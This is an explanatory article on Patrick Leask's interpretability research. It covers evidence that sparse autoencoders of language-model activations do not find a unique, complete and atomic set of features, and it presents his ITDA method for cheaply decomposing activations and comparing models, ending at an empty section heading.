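# Patrick Leask on the limits of sparse autoencoders

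## Sparse autoencoders and the hope of finding a model's true features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers train to split a language model's internal activity into parts a person can understand. Patrick Leask, a doctoral student in computer science at Durham University, and several co-authors argue that the parts a researcher gets depend on the size of the SAE, and that many of them can be broken down further, so they do not make up one true list.

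*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) made this case at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The work came out of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, where Leask worked with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Leask had earlier spent four years as a software engineer. He also helped design an SAE variant called BatchTopK, and in 2025 he presented ITDA, a way to decompose activations that needs less compute. On his website, Leask describes himself as an Astra fellow mentored by Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes Astra as a funded, in-person programme for AI safety research. Nearly all of Leask's public work is joint, but in July 2025 he gave a talk alone, "Beyond SAEs for Mechanistic Interpretability", at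 *Interpreting intelligent machines?*, an AI Forensics symposium in Berlin.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The simplest way to interpret an activation would be to read it one number at a time. In some layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron, so researchers might hope to find, for example, one neuron that stands for citations and another for Korean.

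In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 such neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. A reader who sees only that it fired can't tell which of the four kinds of text set it off.

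The main proposed explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". A model with more useful features than neurons can still represent each feature as its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. The directions overlap, so each neuron is part of many of them. This works as long as few features are present at once, because the model can then usually distinguish which features produced a given activation. Many features are rare enough for this to work. Arabic script, for example, made up 0.13% of the training tokens in the Anthropic study.

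Superposition isn't the only reason a neuron might respond to several features. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is right whenever A occurs and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The mixed neuron does better even though nothing is in superposition. The Anthropic team had also tried and failed to train models with readable neurons. For both reasons, they decided to leave the model as it was and decompose its activations afterwards.

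### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a large learned dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, settles which dictionary entries to use and how strongly:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

Here **x** is the activation. The matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ holds learned weights and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$ learned offsets, and between them they give every dictionary entry a score. The function σ sets low scores to zero and lets none be negative. What comes out, **f**(**x**), has one number per dictionary entry, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then turns these numbers back into an activation:

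$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry's strength, then adds the results and a fixed offset, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$, to get the reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. One of the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, takes in activations of 768 numbers. Its dictionary has 24,576 entries, of which about 43 are active on an average token.

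Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error: take the difference between the activation and its reconstruction at every entry, square it and add up. In the second term, S measures how far **f**(**x**) is from sparse, and the number λ sets how much that counts. A higher λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. (Some designs add a third term to revive entries that have stopped firing.)

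An SAE is trained without labels, so researchers work out what an entry stands for afterwards, by reading the passages that activate it most or by having a language model read them. Neither term of the loss measures what an entry means or what the language model does with the activation, so an SAE could in principle score well with entries that play no part in the model's behaviour.

That is why Bricken and colleagues checked individual entries by hand. One entry, in a dictionary of 4,096, seemed to stand for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens that activated it and 98% of those that activated it strongly. When the researchers removed the entry's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that behaved most like this entry responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed it.

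Leask and colleagues call an entry in an SAE's dictionary a latent, to distinguish it from a feature of the language model. Every SAE has latents by construction, but whether a given latent corresponds to a feature is an empirical question. The older literature tends to use "feature" for both, which makes this question easy to overlook.

The latents also depend on choices the researcher makes before training, most obviously dictionary size. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The mean squared error fell with each increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so researchers can't choose a size from reconstruction error alone.

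Researchers also choose the sparsity level, which they usually report as L0, the average number of latents active on one input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which latents blended correlated features when L0 was too low and mixed features in other ways when it was too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that L0 is too low in many commonly used SAEs.

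Architecture matters as well, mainly in how it enforces sparsity. The original ReLU design penalises the sum of the latents' strengths, which has the side effect of shrinking them. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents on each input. BatchTopK applies that quota across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. The training data also matters. Leask's GPT-2 SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens of web text, and Anthropic's on 8 billion activations. The random seed matters too, because it sets the initial weights.

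### The conjecture of 2023 and the base64 example

If the latents changed with each of these decisions, a list of the latents would reflect the researcher's settings as much as the model. In 2023, researchers hoped that at least the dependence on dictionary size would be harmless. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary size were unlimited. They called these the "true features". A small dictionary would represent the same features more coarsely, with one latent standing for a cluster of similar ones. The exact size would then matter less, and a small dictionary could summarize a large one.

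They had some evidence that latents track something real. They trained a second language model from a different random seed, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the closest counterpart of each latent from the first model. The median correlation between counterparts was 0.72, against 0.46 for the two models' neurons. Latents therefore matched better than neurons, but this is only modest evidence for a unique list of features, since the two models shared an architecture and a dataset and many latents still had no close match. The authors stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

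The same paper found that a single latent in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which later raised doubts about the conjecture. The dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 text, which represents binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it fired on base64 strings that decode into ASCII text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents. The researchers called this feature splitting, although strictly it is latents that split.

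Splitting is to be expected if the conjecture is right, since a larger dictionary should resolve finer detail. Some of that detail is clearly in the model. The digit latent makes another digit less likely as the next token, which is correct because the software that cuts text into tokens would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The smallest dictionary also has a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has one for "the" in machine learning text, which raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The model predicts different things in these cases, so the distinction isn't an artifact of the SAE.

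But nothing in these examples suggests that the splitting ever stops, and a more specific latent isn't necessarily closer to a true feature of the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a split could reflect structure in the model, or it could improve the SAE's training objective without recovering any further features. Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents sometimes merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, which is harder to explain if a larger dictionary simply shows the same features in finer detail.

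*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the worry that larger dictionaries will always find more features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer the finer the ruler. The paper tests this on toy networks of 64 neurons, trained on a puzzle simple enough to put a known limit on the number of meaningful features. Dictionary sizes ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the count of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty it kept climbing at every size tested, and with an extreme one features vanished altogether. So a stable count is possible, at least in a toy network. It is difficult to apply this to a language model because nobody knows the right count in advance, and a plateau at one penalty setting doesn't by itself show that the setting was right.

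### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues made the hope of finding a model's true features easier to test by stating the requirements for a true list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic.

A set of features is unique if no different set describes the activations equally well. Two equally good SAEs with different latents, trained on the same activations, would be evidence against uniqueness. The cleanest test is to change only the random seed between training runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between such runs as a precondition for anything stronger, because runs that recover different dictionaries can't reliably be recovering the true one.

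Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents, changing only the random seed between runs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if a latent in that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller number in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

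Removing unstable latents hurt the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many of the unstable kind. The unstable latents tended to fire on punctuation, word fragments and other surface patterns. But they weren't pure noise, because those from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space. Any two arrows that don't lie along the same line are enough to describe every point on a flat plane, and there are endlessly many such pairs. In the same way, the SAEs appear to describe the same space using different directions. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, add that one can largely predict from a single run which latents are stable, and that latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary are more likely to be stable.

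Strict uniqueness therefore fails, but a large core of latents comes fairly close to it. This is a better result for SAEs than the statement "different seeds give different latents" suggests. However, it holds between runs with the same settings, and gives little evidence about what happens when the researcher changes the dictionary size.

A set of features is complete if it leaves out no feature needed to explain the model. A latent in a larger SAE that carries information a smaller one lacks would be evidence that the smaller one's set is incomplete. Leask and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's later work, in which a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. This alone is not very damaging, because Bricken and colleagues never expected a small dictionary to contain everything, and the natural response is to train a bigger one.

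Whether that reply works depends on the third property, atomicity, which means that no unit divides into smaller meaningful units. A latent would be evidence against it if its decoder direction were a combination of other readable directions. A latent can have one clear meaning and still fail this test. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and represent the blue square with just one.

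The training loss is lower for the second arrangement. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation is their sum. The six-latent SAE rebuilds it perfectly with two latents at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. The nine-latent SAE rebuilds it just as well with a single "blue square" latent at strength √2, about 1.41. Using the combined latent gives a smaller penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their strengths, although that latent contains no information beyond "blue" and "square". Enlarging the dictionary is the obvious remedy for incompleteness, but it also makes room for more latents like "blue square". Leask and colleagues found both problems when they compared SAEs of different sizes.

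## 2024 to early 2025: experiments on whether the features are complete and indivisible

The experiments behind the ICLR paper first appeared in two forum posts. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), posted in July, described moving latents from one SAE into another to find out what a larger dictionary adds. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024), posted six weeks later, described breaking individual latents into parts. The ICLR paper combines the two methods. Leask was a joint first author of both posts, and he shares first authorship of the paper with Bart Bussmann, an independent researcher.

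### What a larger dictionary adds

A larger SAE could reconstruct activations better because it contains information that the smaller one lacks, or because it splits the same information into finer pieces. SAE stitching tests which is the case by adding the contribution of a latent from one SAE to the output of the other and checking whether the error falls. This is possible without any conversion because an SAE's output is a sum and both SAEs reconstruct the same activations.

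Bussmann and Leask started with two SAEs, of 768 and 1,536 latents, for the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For every latent in the larger SAE, they looked for the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. A latent for the word "with" had a near-duplicate, at a cosine similarity of 0.99. A latent for "make sure" had no counterpart, and its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

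They then added the 1,536 latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. Latents with a similarity below about 0.7 almost always reduced the error. More similar latents tended to increase it, because the smaller SAE already represented their information, so the reconstruction included it twice. Leask and colleagues call latents below the threshold "novel" and latents above it "reconstruction latents".

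By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE had 18% less error than the smaller one (2.22 versus 2.72), so the novel latents alone gave roughly half the benefit of doubling the dictionary.

This is good evidence that the smaller SAE is incomplete. If it had represented everything, only more coarsely, the added latents would mostly have repeated what was there and made the reconstruction worse. The smaller SAE's error is also higher, as one would expect, on text where the "make sure" latent is active (3.29) than on other text (2.70). The gap is much smaller for the larger SAE (2.52 against 2.23). Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 novel latents.

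The exact count of novel latents is less reliable. Bussmann and Leask say they chose the threshold of 0.7 "somewhat arbitrarily", although it is near the point where added latents start to raise the error. It is also close to 1/√2, which is the similarity between a "blue square" direction and each of its two parts, if the parts are equally long and at right angles. A compound of three such parts has a similarity of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, to each part, so it would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary already contained all three. Some of the 657 novel latents could be compounds of this kind, but probably not most, since adding a compound whose parts are already active should raise the error.

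Leask and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B, a more recent Google model, using two SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. Latents again divided into those that helped and those that hurt, but the best similarity threshold was 0.4 instead of 0.7. Researchers therefore can't carry a threshold over from one model to another and have to recalibrate it by checking how the error changes.

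Simply adding reconstruction latents does harm, so Leask and colleagues linked each one to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembled closely enough, then swapped each linked group as a whole. Swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, though many made the reconstruction slightly worse. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, the researchers could move gradually from the 768-latent SAE to one with 12,288.

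Bussmann and Leask also tried to use stitching to build a better SAE. They collected novel latents from SAEs of several sizes and retrained the decoder. Their "Frankenstein's SAE" reconstructed activations better with about 40,000 latents than an ordinary SAE did with 98,304. However, it used many more latents at once. A version with 10,485 latents had about 110 active on an average input, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. An ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also reconstruct better, so this doesn't establish that stitched dictionaries are better.

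Many of the linked groups were familiar cases of feature splitting. For example, the 768-latent SAE has one latent for weekdays, and the 49,152-latent SAE has separate latents for the individual days. The weekday latent points roughly in their average direction. But some latents in a larger SAE closely resembled several latents in the smaller one. One would expect this if the larger SAE had combined existing latents, as in the "blue square" example, rather than split a broad latent into narrower ones.

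### Breaking latents into meta-latents

The saving in the blue square example follows from simple geometry, and Leask and colleagues did not measure it in their SAEs. A combined latent is also worth including in the dictionary only if its parts often occur together. Bussmann and colleagues argue that this is common in real text. For example, mentions of Albert Einstein nearly always involve physics, fame and Germany, so the sparsest option is a single Einstein latent whose direction includes all three.

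To look for such parts, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE that rebuilds the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a language model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. Its dictionary had only 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and it used about four of them to rebuild each direction. Each meta-latent therefore had to help rebuild the directions of about 85 latents on average, which pushes the meta-SAE towards parts that many latents share.

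The Einstein latent broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby had meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and, less obviously, Californian cities.

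These decompositions are easy to read, but the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Bussmann and colleagues accept that the Einstein latent is more than the sum of its meta-latents. The remainder might be specific to Einstein, or it might have further parts.

To avoid relying on hand-picked examples, Leask and colleagues also ran a test on 1,000 randomly chosen latents. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first wrote descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. Given the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents, it then had to choose the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. Choosing between Einstein and another German physicist would be a harder test of whether the meta-latents capture what is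 distinctive about a latent.

Many of the meta-latents also had a close counterpart in an ordinary small SAE, the GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often compositions of latents found in smaller SAEs.

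Bussmann and colleagues showed how this relates to splitting by training another meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, that latent had split into seven latents. Most of these kept the original meta-latent and added others, such as "verbs used as nouns" for "talk" as a noun, or "let's" and "I want to" for talk about the future. The researchers warn that this is partly a result of their setup. Directions close to those in the small SAEs occur at several dictionary sizes, so they appear more often in the training data, and the meta-SAE is more likely to give them their own meta-latents.

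### Does compressibility show that latents have parts?

A commenter on the post objected that one might be able to train a small, imperfect meta-SAE even on an ideal SAE. The meta-SAE could save space by dropping rare properties with little loss, so compressing a set of latents wouldn't show that they were compounds. Nanda replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. He added that he wasn't sure such an SAE was possible, or even desirable.

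Nanda's reply answers part of the objection. GPT-2 activations have 768 dimensions, so four directions chosen from 2,304 can account for only a small part of a random direction. An explained variance of 55% therefore means that the latents are strongly related. But related latents aren't necessarily compounds. German and French might be two basic features in a model and still have similar directions, because they affect its predictions in similar ways. A meta-SAE could then represent the similarity as a shared part, "European language", that the model never uses separately. The result is strong evidence that the latents aren't a list of unrelated units, but weaker evidence that the model itself builds Einstein out of "German" and "scientist".

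*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises a more general form of this problem. It argues that methods which decompose activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations rather than the features that the model's computations use. In the blue square case, decoder directions alone don't show whether later layers use colour and shape separately or respond to the combination.

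Bussmann and colleagues ran a small experiment that changed the model's behaviour, which gets closer to an answer. They tried to replace four facts about Tokyo (its country, language, continent and currency) with the facts about Paris. GPT-2 small is poor at writing out such facts, so they compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. When they switched off the Tokyo latent and switched on the Paris latent, all four answers changed to the ones for Paris.

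Meta-latents allowed a more selective edit. The researchers removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents (city references, names starting with T, and references to Japan) and added one from Paris, for features of Romance languages. The model then preferred French and the euro as Tokyo's language and currency, but still placed the city in Japan and in Asia. Its preference for the correct country weakened, with "Japan" falling from over 300 times as likely as "France" to less than three times as likely.

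Four facts allow 15 combinations of edits, and only four of these worked. All four included the currency, so none changed the country or the continent alone. The researchers found them by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, which makes a few successes less surprising. One edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us", and the authors say they have no satisfying explanation for this. They also didn't measure whether the edits damaged the model in other ways. The experiment shows that meta-latents can have separate effects on a model's answers, but it is too small to show that they are the parts the model uses.

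Bussmann and colleagues claim only that some latents are more atomic than others. They point out that meta-latents could themselves be compounds, and that a meta-SAE with as many entries as the original SAE would just learn the same latents again. Even so, their claim undermines the assumption that a latent with one clear meaning must be a basic unit.

### Whether a second training run finds the same latents

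Stitching and meta-SAEs mostly compare dictionaries of different sizes. A commenter on the July post suggested comparing SAEs of the same size with different random seeds. Leask and colleagues report such a comparison for GPT-2 SAEs in the appendix of the ICLR paper. The result is fairly favourable to SAEs, as 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) got much lower figures in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data, changing only the random seed. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, the paired SAEs shared only 30% of their latents.

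| Study | Model | SAE type | Latents in each SAE | Rule for a match | Matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | ReLU | Same size within each pair | Decoder similarity above 0.7 to any latent | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK | 32,768 | One-to-one pairs, with encoder and decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK | About 131,000 | Same as for Pythia | 30% |

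The matching rules differ in two ways. First, Leask and colleagues let several latents match the same counterpart, while Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that gives each latent its own partner and maximises the average similarity. This matters little, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they took each latent's nearest neighbour. Second, Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match, and the encoder and decoder comparisons to pick the same partner. This makes their rule stricter, but encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated, so the added requirement is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

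The type and size of the SAE probably explain more. Paulo and Belrose trained several types on GPT-2. Those with a penalty on the sum of strengths, including the ReLU design that Leask and colleagues used, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Agreement also fell as the dictionary grew, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the over 90% agreement in earlier GPT-2 studies to architecture and dictionary size.

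Therefore, neither 94% nor 30% describes the seed dependence of SAEs in general. The higher figure comes from a small model and an older SAE design, while the lower one comes from a larger model and a design that was state of the art when Paulo and Belrose wrote. The trend with size is stronger evidence against a unique list of features than any single figure. If larger dictionaries were approaching a model's true features, separate runs should agree more as the dictionary grows, but they agreed less. Some of this decline could be because large SAEs need more training than they got, which would fit with the finding that longer training helped.

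Some latents that appear in only one run are still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. These latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but a substantial number scored well. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE will miss some interpretable latents that another seed would have found, so seed dependence is also a form of incompleteness.

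Researchers might reduce the problem by combining runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct latents from different seeds and built more stable SAEs from them that explained as much of the variance. Pooling makes the dictionary less dependent on one seed, but it doesn't show that the pooled latents are atomic.

### The position of Leask and colleagues

Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set of units. They call the choice of dictionary size "subjective" and recommend trying several sizes to see which works best for the task. Their tests support this advice. On eight datasets, they measured how well a single latent could predict a known property, such as whether an Amazon review was positive. The best dictionary size varied between datasets, and a bigger dictionary wasn't reliably better. A separate test measured how well one concept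 could be removed without disturbing others, and scores tended to fall as the dictionary grew.

Leask and his co-authors say that SAEs may still be useful tools. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and say that researchers should explore other ways of looking for them. Their methods do not identify canonical units or the right dictionary size for a given task. They studied only two language models, and none of the very large SAEs that Anthropic had trained by then.

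The model's activations limit which latents an SAE can usefully learn, but leave room for more than one good dictionary. Dictionary size, architecture and seed affect which latents a researcher gets, and whether a word like "talk" has one latent or seven. But they don't explain why the smaller SAE does badly on exactly the text where the missing "make sure" latent is active, or why 94% of latents in one kind of SAE have a counterpart in another run. EleutherAI, the research group of Paulo and Belrose, says in a blog post citing the meta-SAE results that the latents can be "somewhat arbitrary", which fits the evidence better than calling them artifacts of training choices.

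## 2025: ITDA, a cheaper way to decompose activations

Leask's next method addresses two practical problems with SAEs, not the search for canonical units. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) argue that SAEs take a lot of compute to train, and that researchers can't directly compare SAEs trained on different language models. They presented the work in July 2025 at ICML, another major machine learning conference. Noura Al Moubayed, like Leask, works in computer science at Durham University.

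Much of the cost of training an SAE comes from data. Researchers run the language model on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens and collect its activations, which is expensive if the model is large. The SAE can also be bigger than the model it decomposes. The largest public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while the model has about 2 billion. Many academic researchers therefore rely on SAEs that others have published. According to Leask and colleagues, the published SAEs covered only models of up to 27 billion parameters.

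Comparing two models' activations is difficult because the models can behave identically even if one's activations are a rotated version of the other's. An SAE learns its decoder directions from one model's activations, so its latents have no built-in relation to those of another model's SAE.

The ITDA paper cites the earlier ICLR paper only for training times and for the finding that an SAE's usefulness depends on its settings. But if no dictionary size is right in general, researchers have to train several SAEs to see which suits their task, and a method that needs little compute becomes more valuable. This is a stronger connection between the two papers, though the ITDA paper doesn't mention it.

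### How ITDA builds its dictionary

An ITDA dictionary has no learned directions. Its entries are activations that the language model produced on particular tokens, each scaled to length 1. There is no trained encoder either. To decompose a new activation, ITDA uses matching pursuit, a procedure that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993 for signal processing. It picks the entry that fits best, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left (the residual). If **r** is the residual and **d** is the entry with the largest dot product with **r**, ignoring sign, one step is:

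$$c = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{r} \leftarrow \mathbf{r} - c\,\mathbf{d}$$

The researcher fixes the number of steps in advance. The coefficient *c* can be negative, whereas an SAE latent's strength can't.

Suppose a dictionary has two entries, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation to decompose is (1, 2). Its dot products with the entries are 1 and 2.2, so matching pursuit picks the second entry with a coefficient of 2.2. This leaves a residual of (−0.32, 0.24) and a squared error of 0.16. It then picks the first entry with a coefficient of −0.32. The residual is now (0, 0.24) and the squared error is 0.0576.

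ITDA uses the same procedure to build its dictionary. It starts with some very common activations, then works through a training text and adds any activation whose squared error exceeds a threshold. With two steps, it would store (1, 2) from the example, scaled to about (0.45, 0.89), if the threshold were 0.05 but not if it were 0.1. ITDA labels each new entry with the prompt and token that produced it, whereas an SAE latent has no such label until someone studies what activates it.

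Matching pursuit doesn't always find the best combination. Coefficients of −0.5 and 2.5 would rebuild (1, 2) exactly from the same two entries. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit, which readjusts all the coefficients after each pick, would find this solution in two steps, and ITDA would then store nothing at either threshold. The pseudocode for building the dictionary specifies the orthogonal variant, but the paper's text and its full description of the solver give the plain one. This difference matters to anyone reimplementing ITDA because it can change the dictionary.

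### Speed and reconstruction quality

Leask and colleagues say that ITDA needs about 1% of the training time and data of an SAE. On GPT-2 small, an ITDA took 8 minutes on average, while the SAEs in the ICLR paper took two to eight hours on comparable hardware. These times imply a speed-up of 15 to 60 times, so the 1% figure for training time is best read as an order of magnitude. The speed-up applies only to training. To encode a token, matching pursuit compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step, so 40 steps require 40 such comparisons, while an SAE's encoder scores all its latents once.

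To measure quality, the researchers replaced a model's activations with their reconstructions and checked how much worse the model became at predicting text. They report this as a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstructed activations, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0.

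On two small Pythia models, ITDAs generally scored better than the original ReLU SAEs but worse than the newer TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B they did substantially worse than the SAEs. The ITDAs were trained on only 1.2 million tokens and the SAEs on hundreds of millions. The researchers say 1.2 million tokens were enough for ITDA to reach its best performance, so more data would probably not have closed the gap. They suggest using the compute this saves to build a larger dictionary instead, and note that dictionary size affects how interpretable ITDAs are, as it does for SAEs.

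It is harder to say whether the entries are as readable as SAE latents. ITDAs and SAEs scored similarly on an automated test in which a language model describes an entry or latent and then predicts which passages activate it. But the authors advise "strong caution" about these benchmarks, which Nanda and other researchers designed for SAEs, because some of the benchmarks rely on assumptions about the decoder that don't hold for ITDA.

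Because ITDAs take little computation to build, the researchers could make them for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, using a million activations and a consumer graphics card. They examined the 70B model's dictionary, which had 17,939 entries, and present three entries, which they say they cherry-picked. One responds to the token "How", another to words of surprise such as "astounds" and "Unbelievable", and a third to offers of help, particularly with homework. These examples show that some entries in a large model's dictionary have a clear meaning, but not how many do. The researchers did not run the standard benchmarks on either Llama model because collecting enough activations would have been too expensive.

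### Comparing two language models

ITDA has a clearer advantage in comparing models. An entry is tied to a passage of text, so a researcher can run ITDA on two models with the same text and check whether it stored the same tokens. Rotating all of a model's activations makes no difference to the result. Matching pursuit uses only dot products, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so it makes the same picks with the same errors. (If one model's activations were all twice as long, the errors would grow as well, and the researcher would have to raise the threshold to match.)

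Leask and colleagues measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of entries that two dictionaries share divided by the number of distinct entries in both together:

$$S = \frac{|D_0 \cap D_1|}{|D_0 \cup D_1|}$$

The index is 1 for identical dictionaries. If two dictionaries have 1,000 entries each and share 700, they have 1,300 distinct entries between them, so the index is 700/1,300, or about 0.54.

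The researchers tested the index on five copies of GPT-2 small and five of the larger GPT-2 medium, which other researchers had trained from different random starting points. The fourth layer of one copy should resemble the fourth layer of another more than it resembles the third or fifth. The researchers therefore used each method to match every layer to its counterpart in another copy, and measured accuracy as the share of layers matched correctly.

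| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA with Jaccard index | 0.88 | 0.89 |

SVCCA and CKA are established measures of how similar two sets of activations are. The method that performs closest to ITDA, relative representations, is also its main inspiration. It describes each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed, random set of reference inputs. ITDA does only negligibly better on GPT-2 small but considerably better on GPT-2 medium, which suggests that it helps to choose the reference inputs by reconstruction error instead of at random. This evidence is limited, however, because it comes from only two sizes of one model family.

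The researchers also pooled the entries from all layers of each model. Copies of the same size had a Jaccard index of 0.56 to 0.59, compared with 0.46 to 0.47 for copies of different sizes, so the index distinguished the two sizes. In another experiment, they built dictionaries for nearly every layer of three Pythia models at intervals of 10,000 training steps. The dictionaries for the first two layers stopped changing in the last third of training, while those for later layers kept changing. Earlier studies had already found that early layers settle first. ITDA's contribution is that it takes little enough compute to build a separate dictionary for each layer and checkpoint.

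The authors suggest a more ambitious use, which they leave to future work: finding what fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) has changed in a model, such as a new tendency to flatter users. Matching layers shows that the index tracks overall similarity, but not that entries found in only one of two models would identify a particular change in behaviour.

### What ITDA leaves unsolved

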